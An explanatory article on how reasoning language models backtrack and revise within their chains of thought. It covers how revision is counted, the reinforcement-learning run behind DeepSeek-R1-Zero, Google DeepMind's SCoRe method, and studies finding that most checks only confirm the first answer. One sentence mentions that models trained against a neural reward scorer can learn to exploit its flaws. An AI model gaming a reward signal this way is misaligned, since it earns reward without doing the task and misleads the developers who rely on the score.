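# Backtracking and retraction in the chains of thought of reasoning models

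## What revision in a chain of thought is and how it is counted

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working, called a chain of thought or a reasoning trace, before it answers. According to OpenAI, a trace can run from a few hundred tokens to tens of thousands, a token being a word or a piece of one. Occasionally the model writes "wait" or "hmm" and then checks, changes or abandons something it wrote earlier. The general term for this is revision. It drew wide attention in early 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek described an "aha moment" in the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which the model learned to re-evaluate its earlier steps. Later that year, the company's researchers published counts showing that words such as "wait" became several times more frequent during that training. Researchers have since argued about where revision comes from and how much it helps.

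Laboratories let models write at such length before answering so that the models can try an approach, test an intermediate result and drop a path that fails. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a model that answers in a single pass "has to get everything right on ...".

### Why a model cannot erase

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, P(xₜ | q, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where q is the question, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the tokens written so far, and xₜ is the next token. The software running the model draws one token from this distribution and adds it to the end of the text.

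A reasoning model cannot delete or replace a token it has already generated. It can only add a sentence that retracts a mistake, and the mistake stays in the text on which all later tokens depend. By contrast, a conventional search program that reaches a dead end restores an earlier state and continues as if the dead end had never happened. *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack* (Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues, 2025) describes the model's process as "sequential, linearized exploration", meaning that the branches of a search are written one after another in a single text.

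The same process produces the final answer. The blog post *what is reasoning* explains that in GPT-OSS, a family of OpenAI models, one special marker opens the reasoning and another opens the answer, and a parser sends the two to separate places.

### The stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Many developers add mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected data, which may include reasoning traces. The result is a base model. It can continue a text, but developers have not yet trained it to follow instructions or rewarded it for right answers.

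In reinforcement learning on final answers, the model writes several solutions to a problem whose answer the developers know, a program compares each final answer with the correct one, and training makes the successful solutions more probable. In its pure form, the reward depends only on the final answer, so a trace full of corrections gets the same reward as a trace with none if both end in the right answer. Zero-RL applies this method directly to a base model, with no earlier fine-tuning on traces. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known example.

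Developers can also skip the trial and error and fine-tune a model on traces that another model wrote. The model learns to predict those traces token by token, so it picks up the other model's wording as well as its methods. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which appears in many experiments, is the base model Qwen2.5-32B fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Other released models were fine-tuned on traces first and then trained with reinforcement learning.

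The OLMo-3 series is important to research on revision because its developers published the models' intermediate versions, which few developers do. In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, to test the 7-billion-parameter model at several stages of its training. Accuracy was 0.1% at the end of the main pretraining stage, 35.7% after mid-training, about 52% for the finished base model and about 85% after zero-RL. A model can thus acquire most of its measurable skill at mathematics, as well as its writing habits, before reinforcement learning starts.

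### A worked example

In this invented example, a reasoning model is asked to add the whole numbers from 1 to 40, leaving out the multiples of 4. It might write the following.

| Line | Text of the trace | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Add in groups: 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, then 5 + 6 + 7 = 18, then 9 + 10 + 11 = 30. | Ordinary working |
| 2 | Alternatively, add all 40 numbers and subtract the multiples of 4. | Switch of approach |
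| 3 | The full sum is 40 × 41 / 2 = 840. Wait, 40 × 41 is 1,640, so half of it is 820. | Local correction |
| 4 | The multiples are 4, 8, and so on up to 36, which add up to 180. So the answer is 820 − 180 = 640. | Candidate answer (wrong) |
| 5 | Hmm, 40 is a multiple of 4 too. The multiples add up to 220, so 640 is wrong. The answer is 820 − 220 = 600. | Retracted candidate answer, with a new one in its place |
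| 6 | Let me check with the groups: ten of them, rising evenly from 6 to 114, give 10 × 60 = 600. That matches, so the answer is 600. | Check that passes |

A candidate answer is an answer to the whole problem that a model states inside the trace. Lines 3 and 5 are both backtracking, since in each the model withdraws something it wrote and resumes from an earlier point, but only in line 5 does it withdraw a candidate answer. Line 5 is a corrective revision because the model replaces a wrong answer with a right one. Line 6 is confirmatory because the answer stays the same.

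Line 2 is harder to classify. The model leaves its first approach even though the sums 6, 18 and 30 were correct and, as line 6 shows, the approach would have worked. A switch therefore doesn't always mean that something failed. The words that open these moves ("alternatively", "wait", "hmm", "let me check") are called revision markers, and they are by far the easiest part of a trace to count.

### Marker words

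Counting markers takes a list of words and a search program. It is easy, repeatable and possible on any text, but the result depends heavily on the list. Searching the example for "wait" alone matches only line 3. The ten reflective words that DeepSeek's researchers counted, which include "wait", "wrong" and "check", match lines 3, 5 and 6 but miss the switch. Kou and colleagues use a longer list that matches all four revisions.

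Longer lists can also count phrases that don't signal revision. The list in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) includes "scratch that" and "I was wrong", but also "rather than" and "on the other hand", which are very common in prose that revises nothing. The list was frozen before the experiments. The paper describes the count as a surface measure that was not checked against hand labels, and uses it only to compare one condition with another.

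Even the word "wait" does not reliably indicate revision. Kou and colleagues report that human annotators judged 15 of 27 occurrences in text from OLMo-3's mid-training stage to be reflective. Counting listed words also misses some revisions, since a model can correct itself without using any of them.

### A language model as judge

The usual remedy is to give a second language model the trace and a definition of revision, and have it label the trace. This can catch corrections that have no marker. The difficulty then lies in defining revision, and researchers have defined "backtracking" in very different ways.

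The prompt in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) covers places where the solver suspects an error and "double checks/corrects/redoes a step", which fits lines 3, 5 and 6 of the example. The prompt in *Prior Prompt Engineering for Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) counts only cases where a model realizes that a path will not work and goes back to try a different one. Read strictly, this definition gives a count of zero for the same trace, because the model abandoned an approach that was working and repaired the other without leaving it. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash label individual steps as backtracking. Their definition includes switches of strategy as well as reversals, so line 2 counts.

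Small details of the judge's prompt may also affect the count. The prompt in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* includes the sentence "We expect that only 10% of solutions will contain backtracking", which could easily pull the count towards 10%.

### Successive candidate answers

A third method tracks the answers a model proposes rather than the wording of its revisions. In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) look for "answer proposals", which are sentences that contain an answer value and after which the reasoning model could plausibly stop within the next couple of sentences. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" counts, but "maybe the answer is X" does not. A language model finds these sentences, so the method still relies on judgement, but the task is narrower than spotting revision.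 The procedure had an average precision of 0.89 against the researchers' own labels.

The worked example has three proposals (640, 600 and 600 again) and two distinct answers. Cheng and colleagues collected more than 9,000 traces from Olmo 3 32B, Qwen 3 32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on five sets of questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. In 84 to 89% of the traces, there was one distinct answer, which the models stated about five to nine times on average. Traces with exactly two answers, like the example, made up 8 to 12%.

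The study also measured how often a marker such as "wait", "but" or "hmm" came next after a proposed answer. This happened at least half the time after proposals in the middle of a trace, but about 2% of the time or less after the last proposal. Most of those markers must therefore have followed an answer that the model went on to repeat. The method cannot detect anything that happens between proposals. For example, correcting the slip in line 3 does not change the list of candidates, even though the slip would have made the final answer wrong.

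### How often models backtrack

Definitions of revision differ so much that a figure for its frequency means little without its unit. *Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features*, a paper at a 2026 workshop of the machine-learning conference ICLR, defines backtracking as the revision of an intermediate reasoning step. It splits traces into chunks, labels them automatically, and finds backtracking in 3 to 10% of chunks. This rate is compatible with models restating their answer five to nine times. A trace of 200 chunks would contain 6 to 20 backtracks at that rate, and restating an answer after a successful check doesn't count as backtracking under this definition.

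The same paper finds that backtracking is highly autocorrelated, so chunks that backtrack tend to be near others that do. (Classifiers that read the model's internal activations predicted the next backtrack better than features of the text did.) An average rate or total count hides this clustering, which seems to matter. *The Shape of Overthinking*, an analysis of 6,000 Qwen3-8B traces on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, finds that early, isolated repairs are often compatible with a correct solution, while incorrect traces more often contain serious backtracks that persist and accumulate late in the trace.

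### When the judge and the annotators disagree

Researchers often care more about a trend, such as whether a model revises more after reinforcement learning, than about the rate of revision itself. A biased measure might still get the trend right if its bias stays constant. Kou and colleagues tested this on 60 sentences from OLMo-3 7B, some from the base model and some from late in its zero-RL training. They counted a sentence as a revision if it changed a value stated earlier, negated an earlier statement or restarted a derivation. Ten annotators with PhD-level training labelled the sentences blind and settled each label by discussion.

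Revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% of sentences in the human labels, which were weighted to account for how the researchers had drawn the sample. But they fell from 26.0% to 12.9% in the labels from the study's main judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

This judge agreed reasonably well with the annotators on individual sentences (κ = 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). But its mistakes were uneven. It labelled far too many of the base model's sentences as revisions, so training appeared to reduce revision even though the base model had rarely revised. A second judge, gpt-oss-20b, agreed with the annotators only slightly better overall (κ = 0.71) but got the direction right, with a rise from 1.5% to 12.9%. Ordinary agreement scores would not have shown that only the second judge was reliable for this comparison.

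The audit covered only sixty sentences, and the 95% interval around the 15.9% runs from 4.4 to 36.0%, so it supports a rise but doesn't establish its size. The annotators also labeled the sentences jointly, so we can't tell how often they would have disagreed working alone. The audit still led Kou and colleagues to drop the judge's revision rates from their main findings and rely on marker counts. On the same training run, "wait" rose from 4.9 per thousand tokens to a peak of 17.0 and ended at 12.4. This matches the direction of the human labels, but counting a word doesn't directly measure revision. Any published trend in revision deserves some suspicion if it rests on one judge and has no human check at both ends.

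### What laboratories disclose

All of these methods need the trace itself, which outsiders cannot get for the strongest models. Anthropic's documentation, which covers Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, states that no setting returns the raw chain of thought. Developers can ask for a summary written by a different model, but by default the newest models return an empty field. Requests that try to draw out the reasoning in the reply may be refused. OpenAI also withholds its models' raw reasoning tokens, including those of GPT-6.2 Astra, and offers optional summaries. Google's *Gemini thinking* also describes providing summaries instead of raw thoughts. DeepSeek's interface, however, returns the chain of thought as text alongside the answer, according to the company's *Thinking Mode*.

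A summary of a chain of thought can't be used to count revision, because it is written by another model that may well omit withdrawn steps. For this reason, Roytburg and colleagues excluded GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Flash from their comparison and used 12 open models instead. Experiments on revision often need more than the text. Researchers need a model's weights to read its activations, and to follow a habit through training they also need the intermediate versions of the model.

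Most of the evidence therefore comes from open-weight models, many with 32 billion parameters or fewer, solving problems whose answers a program can check. For now, only the developers of the largest closed models can measure whether those models revise in the same way.

There are three competing interpretations of this evidence. The first is that reinforcement learning teaches revision as a skill, because a model that catches its own errors gets more reward. The second is that revision mostly confirms the model's first answer, so it lengthens the trace far more often than it changes the result. The third is that models learn to revise from reasoning text in their training data, and reinforcement learning mainly changes how often they do it.

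## The case that reinforcement learning teaches models to correct themselves

On this view, models learn to correct themselves by trial and error. A model working on hard problems makes mistakes, and some of its traces happen to include a sentence that repairs one. Those traces end in the right answer more often than similar traces without the repair, so training makes them more probable. Developers don't have to show the model how to revise. If this is right, a trained model should revise more readily when it has gone wrong, and should get more answers right as a result. The best-known evidence is the zero-RL run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

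### The DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

DeepSeek first described the run in *DeepSeek-R1*, a technical report from January 2025. A revised account by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* that September and added details of the training.

Guo and colleagues started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic. In a short template, they asked for the reasoning and then the answer, each between its own tags. They left out any advice to reflect or check because they wanted to see which habits would develop without it. They explain that they skipped fine-tuning on worked solutions because they expected human patterns of reasoning to limit what the model would try.

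The model earned one reward for a correct final answer and another of equal weight for putting its reasoning inside the right tags. For coding problems, a program ran the model's code on test cases. The researchers chose not to score the traces with a neural network, since models can learn to exploit such a scorer's flaws.

The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares a model's attempts at the same question. DeepSeek-R1-Zero wrote 16 traces per question, and the algorithm gave each trace i the score

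Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R₁₆)) / std(R₁, …, R₁₆),

where Rᵢ is the reward for that trace and std is the standard deviation. Suppose four of the 16 traces reach the right answer and all of them use the tags properly. The four successful traces then score about +1.73 each, and the twelve failures about −0.58. Training raises the probability of what the model wrote in the successful traces and lowers the probability of what it wrote in the failures.

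The score applies to a whole trace. If the model wrote "wait" and then repaired a mistake, both get credit for the right answer, but so does every unnecessary check in the same trace. When all 16 traces are right, or all are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The model therefore learns only from questions that it gets right in some traces and wrong in others, and these are also questions where a repair can change the result.

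The training run lasted 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the January report and to 77.9% in the *Nature* paper. The average response also lengthened throughout the run, until the model was generating hundreds to thousands of tokens per problem.

### Reflective words and the "aha moment"

In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), DeepSeek's researchers tracked how often the model used ten reflective words, chosen by three experts, during training. Their total count rose five- to sevenfold. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The researchers concluded that the model learns different forms of reflection at different stages of training.

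These are raw counts, and the traces grew longer at the same time. A model that doubles its output will write "but" and "however" about twice as often without reflecting any more per sentence. Length alone could explain part of the five- to sevenfold rise, and possibly most of it.

Longer traces don't explain the rise in "wait" well, because the word was almost absent at first. But the spikes in its use began at about step 8,200, when Guo and colleagues doubled the maximum trace length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. They attribute a jump in both accuracy and length to that change, and the higher limit may also have contributed to the spikes. The rise in "wait" per thousand tokens that Kou and colleagues found in OLMo-3 7B is better evidence of a change in behavior, because it adjusts for trace length.

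The "aha moment" comes from an intermediate version of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which is trying to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a > 1. The model squares both sides twice and reaches x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0. It later writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", returns to the original equation and starts squaring again. *DeepSeek-R1* presents this as the point where the model learns to give a problem more time by re-evaluating its first approach.

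The passage is weaker evidence of self-correction than its fame suggests. The fourth-degree equation is correct, and the model could have reached the answer by factoring it and discarding the false solutions that squaring introduces. The second attempt begins with the same step as the first. DeepSeek left out part of the working and ended the excerpt before any answer, so readers can't tell whether the model had found a mistake or whether going back helped.

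The company's claims became a little more cautious between the two versions. In January, its researchers wrote that reflection and the exploration of alternatives "arise spontaneously" during training, and argued that the right incentives are enough for a model to develop advanced strategies by itself. In the September version, they repeated the point about incentives but wrote that reflection "seemed to emerge organically" and gave more credit to the pretrained model's potential.

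Models may also be able to correct themselves without exclamations like "wait". Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note in *Understanding Aha Moments* that Xie and colleagues, who replicated this kind of training, saw complex self-correction without the "wait, wait" tone. Counting uses of "wait" would have missed this self-correction.

### When revision raises accuracy

A short calculation explains how a reward for final answers alone can favour revision. Let p be the chance that a model's first answer is right. The model revises a wrong answer with probability h, and each such revision repairs the answer with probability r. It revises a right answer with probability f, and each of those revisions spoils the answer with probability s. Its final accuracy is then

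p(1 − fs) + (1 − p)hr.

The first term is the share of answers that start right and stay right, and the second is the share that start wrong and end right. Revision therefore raises accuracy when the model repairs more answers than it spoils, which happens when (1 − p)hr > pfs.

With the illustrative values h = 0.5, r = 0.4, f = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a model that gets 70% of its first answers right gains 6 percentage points from repairs and loses 1.4 to spoiled answers, a net gain of 4.6. A model with the same values that starts at 95% gains 1 point and loses 1.9, a net loss of 0.9. Gains and losses are equal when first-answer accuracy p is hr / (hr + fs), or about 91% here.

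Revision can help most on problems that a model often gets wrong. Results in the *Nature* supplement fit this. During training, DeepSeek-R1-Zero quickly reached 90 to 95% accuracy on the three easiest levels of the MATH benchmark and stayed there, while its accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90%. However, better first attempts would produce the same pattern, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from revision.

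The formula may also explain why a model might learn to check far more than it needs to. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained without a length penalty. If a check almost never makes a right answer wrong, fs is close to zero, and even a small chance of fixing a wrong answer makes the check worthwhile. Reinforcement learning could then teach a useful skill and still produce traces in which most checks change nothing.

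### Self-correction before reasoning models

Earlier language models mostly failed to improve their answers by reviewing them. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again, without telling them whether they had been right. On GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math word problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and to 89.0% after two. Llama-2 70B fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on GSM8K, but on multiple-choice questions about common sense it dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The researchers suggest that the wrong options often looked relevant to the question, so asking the model to reconsider pushed it towards them.

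The models could repair some mistakes. When the researchers used the answer key to stop the process as soon as an answer was right, GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 75.9% to 84.3%. Stopping there set f to zero in the formula. Without the key, according to Huang and colleagues, the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct.

These models are several generations old, and their developers had not trained them to write long reasoning traces. Even so, they show that a model can be good at solving problems and bad at deciding which of its answers to change.

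A year later, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to improve that decision. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* describes their method, SCoRe. Gemini 1.5 Flash attempted a competition problem, was told that its solution might contain an error, and answered again. The team compared SCoRe with the model without further training and with supervised fine-tuning on pairs of wrong and right solutions. The figures below are percentages of all test problems.

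| Training | First answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong | Second answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 41.4 |
| Supervised, on pairs of solutions | 52.4 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 54.2 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 5.8 | 1.4 | 64.4 |

The two middle columns of results correspond to (1 − p)hr and pfs. Before training, the model spoiled more than three times as many answers as it repaired, but after SCoRe it repaired about four times as many as it spoiled.

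Most of that improvement came from leaving right answers alone, so learning to self-correct seems to be largely a matter of learning when not to revise. The share of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones fell from about 30% to about 2%, while the share of wrong answers that it fixed rose only from about 10% to 14.5%. If those rates held at other levels of accuracy, revision would have helped the untrained model only when fewer than a quarter of its first answers were right. It would have helped the trained model until about 86% of its first answers were right.

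### Practice on a model's own mistakes

Fine-tuning on examples of corrections would take much less compute than reinforcement learning. The main argument against it is that the errors in the examples differ from the ones the model makes. A model trained to correct errors from another source may not recognise its own, and even a collection of its own errors goes out of date as training changes the model. In reinforcement learning, the model generates every trace it is trained on, so it learns from the errors it currently makes.

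Kumar and colleagues found evidence in both mathematics and coding that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model to correct answers it is given without teaching it to correct its own. As they fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on pairs of solutions, it became better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the original model and worse at correcting the new answers it wrote itself. In the coding experiments with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the supervised model repaired PaLM 2's faulty programs almost as well as the SCoRe model did (59.8% against 60.6%). When the models revised their own programs, the supervised model's accuracy fell by 1.8 points, while the SCoRe model's rose by 12.2.

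In December 2025, Wu, Kapur and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, using an idea from self-driving cars. A driving system trained only on good driving can drift towards the edge of its lane because its training data has no examples of recovery. Engineers have addressed this by artificially shifting the car's position during training and teaching the system to steer back.

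The researchers tried the equivalent with small versions of Qwen2.5-Math, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2, each with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. The tasks were multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on correct solutions only. For a second copy, they planted one to four errors in a fifth of the solutions and followed each with "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained this copy to write the admission and the correction, but not the error.

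It helped little. Accuracy rose by less than 5% on multiplication, and on Sudoku by roughly 10% for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma. To find out why, the researchers cut solutions off just after an error and had the second copy continue. On Sudoku, Qwen recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of errors the first copy had made naturally. On multiplication, Gemma recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones. Qwen did best on multiplication, where it recognised 78% of the natural errors, but it corrected only 40% of them, against 99% of the planted ones.

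Unrealistic planted errors don't seem to explain this result. In a test on multiplication, the researchers generated 10,000 planted errors for each of 100 natural ones, and the exact natural error was among them in at least 95% of cases. They concluded that the context mattered, because a natural error occurs where the model is prone to make it, so the wrong step is still likely when the model tries again. Consistent with this, the models' outputs often contained an admission of a mistake followed by the same mistake.

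Wu and colleagues argue that their results help explain the success of reinforcement learning, but they didn't train any models with it for comparison. Their test also used errors from a twin of the model rather than from the model itself. The experiment is good evidence that their training method fails in very small models, but weaker evidence that only reinforcement learning could succeed.

DeepSeek's own results count against that stronger claim. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that Qwen2.5-32B scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME after fine-tuning on traces from DeepSeek-R1, against 47.0% when DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning to the same base model. In those traces, DeepSeek-R1 was correcting its own mistakes, not Qwen's. The scores don't show how much revision contributed, but Qwen evidently became a strong reasoning model without practising on its own mistakes. A defender of the first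 view can still argue that some model had to learn by practice before others could copy it.

### Training that rewards answers without producing revision

The SCoRe experiments also exposed a gap in the basic argument. When Kumar and colleagues first used ordinary reinforcement learning and rewarded a correct second answer, both answers became more accurate, but the difference in accuracy between them did not improve. The model soon learned to leave its first answer unchanged. The formula allows for this, since a model can raise its final accuracy by increasing p instead of hr. On the training problems, a better first attempt gets the same reward as a successful correction.

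The team therefore had to design SCoRe to favour revision. In the first stage, they trained the model to improve its second answer while keeping its first close to what the original model would have written. In the second stage, they added a bonus of α(R₂ − R₁), where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards for the two answers and α is a positive constant. The bonus raised the total reward when the model corrected a wrong answer and lowered it when the model replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The full method gained 4.4 points between the first and second answers, compared with 2.6 without the bonus and 2.2 without the first stage.

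DeepSeek-R1-Zero had no such bonus, and nobody has established why it kept revising without one. The reason may be that it could check and change its work at any point in a single trace, while SCoRe's model had to finish one answer before attempting another. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training problems may also have been harder relative to its ability, leaving it more errors to correct. Or its base model might already have tended to reflect, so that training only had to strengthen the habit.

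In *SRPO* (2025), a replication by the Kwaipilot team at the Chinese company Kuaishou, the choice of training problems clearly affected how the model reasoned. The team applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-32B with a template modelled on DeepSeek's. Training on mathematics alone produced steadily longer responses, in which the model checked and re-examined its steps. Training on coding problems alone improved coding scores, but the responses stayed short and the model often wrote a program without reasoning first. Mixing the two gave inconsistent results. Starting with mathematics and adding code later worked better, raising accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 40.5% to 44.3% and on a coding benchmark from 35.1% to 38.7%.

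The same base model developed different habits on different problems, which gives some support to the view that practice shapes revision. But the coding run shows that a model can earn more reward for final answers without learning to revise. The evidence on behaviour consists of response lengths and sample traces, so it doesn't show how often the model revised or how often revising helped.

### Backtracking in a model without words

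Something like revision can also occur in a model that writes no reasoning. In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied HUGINN-0125, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that passes its internal state through the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces a word. Its developers trained it with varying numbers of passes, so it can give an answer after any pass. Cui and Ye ran it for 30 passes on 260 multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability of each of the four options after every pass.

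An instance counted as a backtrack when one option led for at least three consecutive passes and a different one later led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32% of instances. On a question about how to classify starfish, the model first favoured "fish" and then moved to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

In 72% of backtracks, the model abandoned the wrong option that was most similar in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance rate of 25%, but a third would be a fairer baseline because their breakdown covers only the three wrong options. The observed rate is still far above that. The model appears to start with a superficial match and often move away from it. It also took longer to settle on an answer when the wrong options were plausible than when they were obviously unrelated to the question.

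Instances with a backtrack were 34% more accurate than those without. Cui and Ye infer that revising makes the model more accurate, but their comparison can't establish this because they compared different instances and didn't prevent the model from backtracking. Only 52% of backtracks ended on the correct answer.

The study shows that a model can change its answer, often for the better, without a phrase such as "wait" to imitate. This supports the idea that revision can be part of solving a problem as well as a style of writing. The study doesn't show that reinforcement learning causes the behaviour, because Cui and Ye describe none in the model's training and attribute the behaviour to repeated computation.

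It also does not establish that written revisions work the same way. An early lead for one option may be only an unfinished calculation, while a candidate answer in a trace is a statement the model has to retract. HUGINN-0125 replaces its internal state on every pass, but a model that reasons in words must continue from text that still contains its mistake.

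## The case that most revision only confirms the first answer

Researchers who have counted corrections in reasoning models' traces have found few, although we would expect to see them if reinforcement learning taught models to correct themselves. A model typically reaches an answer, restates and rechecks it, and gives the same answer at the end. On this second view, reasoning models are accurate mainly because their first answers are good.

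### Counting changes of answer

The main evidence comes from *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025), which tested eight open-weight reasoning models with 7 to 685 billion parameters. Four were trained with reinforcement learning (MiMo-7B-RL, gpt-oss-20b, Magistral-Small-2506 and DeepSeek-R1-0528), and the other four were trained on larger models' output (Qwen3-8B and three models distilled from versions of DeepSeek-R1).

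Each model wrote 3,427 traces on five sets of mathematics problems. It made 32 attempts at each problem from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, four at each problem from the AMC (an easier American contest), and one at each problem in Olympiad Bench and MATH-500.

The researchers found the candidate answers by giving another model, gpt-oss-120b, the problem and the numbered lines of the trace. The model listed every line that answered the whole problem or was one trivial step from answering it. For example, if a problem asks for the last three digits of N, a line that gives N as 123,456 counts as the answer 456. Each restatement of an answer counts as another candidate. A separate program then marked each candidate right or wrong.

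Human annotators accepted about 94% of the 426 candidates from a sample of 100 traces. They looked only at lines the extractor had picked out, so this check doesn't measure how many candidates the extractor missed.

Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidates a reflection, and they sort reflections by what happened to the answer.

| Earlier candidate | Next candidate | Type |
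|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Confirmatory |
| Wrong | Right | Corrective |
| Wrong | Different wrong answer | Neither |
| Right | Wrong | Neither |

Over 90% of reflections were confirmatory, and in most models fewer than 2% were corrective. Averaged over the five benchmarks, final answers were only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more accurate than first candidate answers. According to the paper, the models spent 16.8 to 47.8% of their tokens on reflection, although the average token counts in its appendix give about 15 to 41%. Magistral-Small spent the most, generating about 9,500 tokens before its first candidate answer and about 6,500 after it.

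In a smaller analysis, *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, another open model, mostly repeated their earlier reasoning when they checked their work after answering. DeepSeek-R1 corrected only five failed answers this way, and all five corrections were to formatting.

### Stopping at the first answer

If later checks rarely matter, a model could save tokens by skipping them. Kang and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B. They trained a small detector, based on Qwen3-1.7B, to recognise sentences that contain a candidate answer, and ended the reasoning as soon as it found one. This saved 29.9% of tokens, but average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%.

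They then added a second small model, which read only the problem and predicted whether checking was likely to correct anything. If it predicted a correction, Qwen3-8B could continue to its third candidate. This used 24.5% fewer tokens, with an accuracy of 81.8%. A more cautious setting saved 12.0% of the tokens and lowered accuracy by one point.

The results for Qwen3-8B differ a good deal between benchmarks. The last three columns are percentages of attempts.

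| Benchmark | Candidates per trace | First candidate right | Right when stopped at first candidate | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 4.3 | 81.7 | 77.9 | 82.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.7 | 67.9 | 65.0 | 70.8 |
| AMC | 5.8 | 91.6 | 90.0 | 92.8 |
| Olympiad Bench | 6.1 | 72.7 | 76.9 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 6.9 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 97.4 |

The two middle columns of percentages should roughly agree, since both measure the accuracy of the first candidate. On Olympiad Bench and MATH-500, the model scored higher when stopped than its extracted first candidates did. Many answers there are expressions rather than whole numbers, so the marking program may have rejected some correct answers because of their form. On the two AIME sets, the model scored lower when stopped, perhaps because the detector sometimes stopped it before it had a real answer.

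### What a passed check is worth

Rare corrections can still remove a large share of errors. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B gave about seven candidate answers per trace, and so made about six reflections. Its accuracy rose by 5.2 points from first candidate to final answer, so at least five traces in every hundred went from wrong to right. One correction in each of those traces would make up less than 1% of all reflections but would have removed two thirds of the wrong first answers. In the stopping test, letting the model continue cut errors from 5.6% to 2.6%, a smaller but still substantial reduction.

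The share of reflections that correct an answer is a poor measure of how useful reflection is. That share is low partly because most first answers are right, and a model that states a right answer seven times adds six confirmations to the count. Kang and colleagues' figures support the claim that most revision only confirms the first answer, but they don't show that checking is useless.

A check that passes leaves the answer unchanged, but the only way to find out whether it passes is to run it. People re-add a column of figures for the same reason, even though the total rarely changes. The accuracy formula in the previous section shows that checking raises accuracy whenever it corrects more answers than it spoils.

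Continuing past the first answer can still take many tokens for each additional right answer. When stopped at its first candidate, Qwen3-8B used about 13,000 tokens for every right answer. Letting it continue used another 4,500 tokens per problem and produced 3.8 more right answers per hundred problems, or about 119,000 tokens for each extra right answer. Using that many tokens is hard to justify for practice problems but reasonable where a mistake would have serious consequences.

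A check also carries no information if the model approves wrong answers as readily as right ones, and reflections that repeat the same wrong answer fail in this way. The extracted answers for AIME 2024 seem to show this, since later reflection removed only about 2% of Qwen3-8B's errors. The stopping test suggests a larger benefit on the same problems, so the size of the effect there is uncertain.

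### Training on repeated checks

Models still become more accurate when trained on long traces full of confirmatory checks. To find out why, Kang and colleagues varied the number of checks in the training data. They took traces by DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended in the right answer and stated it more than six times. They cut each trace at points from its first to its sixth candidate answer, then had the model that wrote the trace supply a final answer.

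This produced six training sets, called cut-at-1 to cut-at-6, with 28 million tokens each. Traces with more checks are longer, so cut-at-6 covered only 3,405 questions, while cut-at-1 covered 6,754. The researchers fine-tuned Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set and compared the results.

With traces from Qwen3-8B, the models trained on cut-at-6 were 4.05 points more accurate on average than those trained on cut-at-1. Of that gain, 3.75 points came from more accurate first answers and 0.3 from later correction. The cut-at-6 models also wrote about 5,600 more tokens per trace after their first candidate answer, so they had learned to do more checking, but it added little accuracy.

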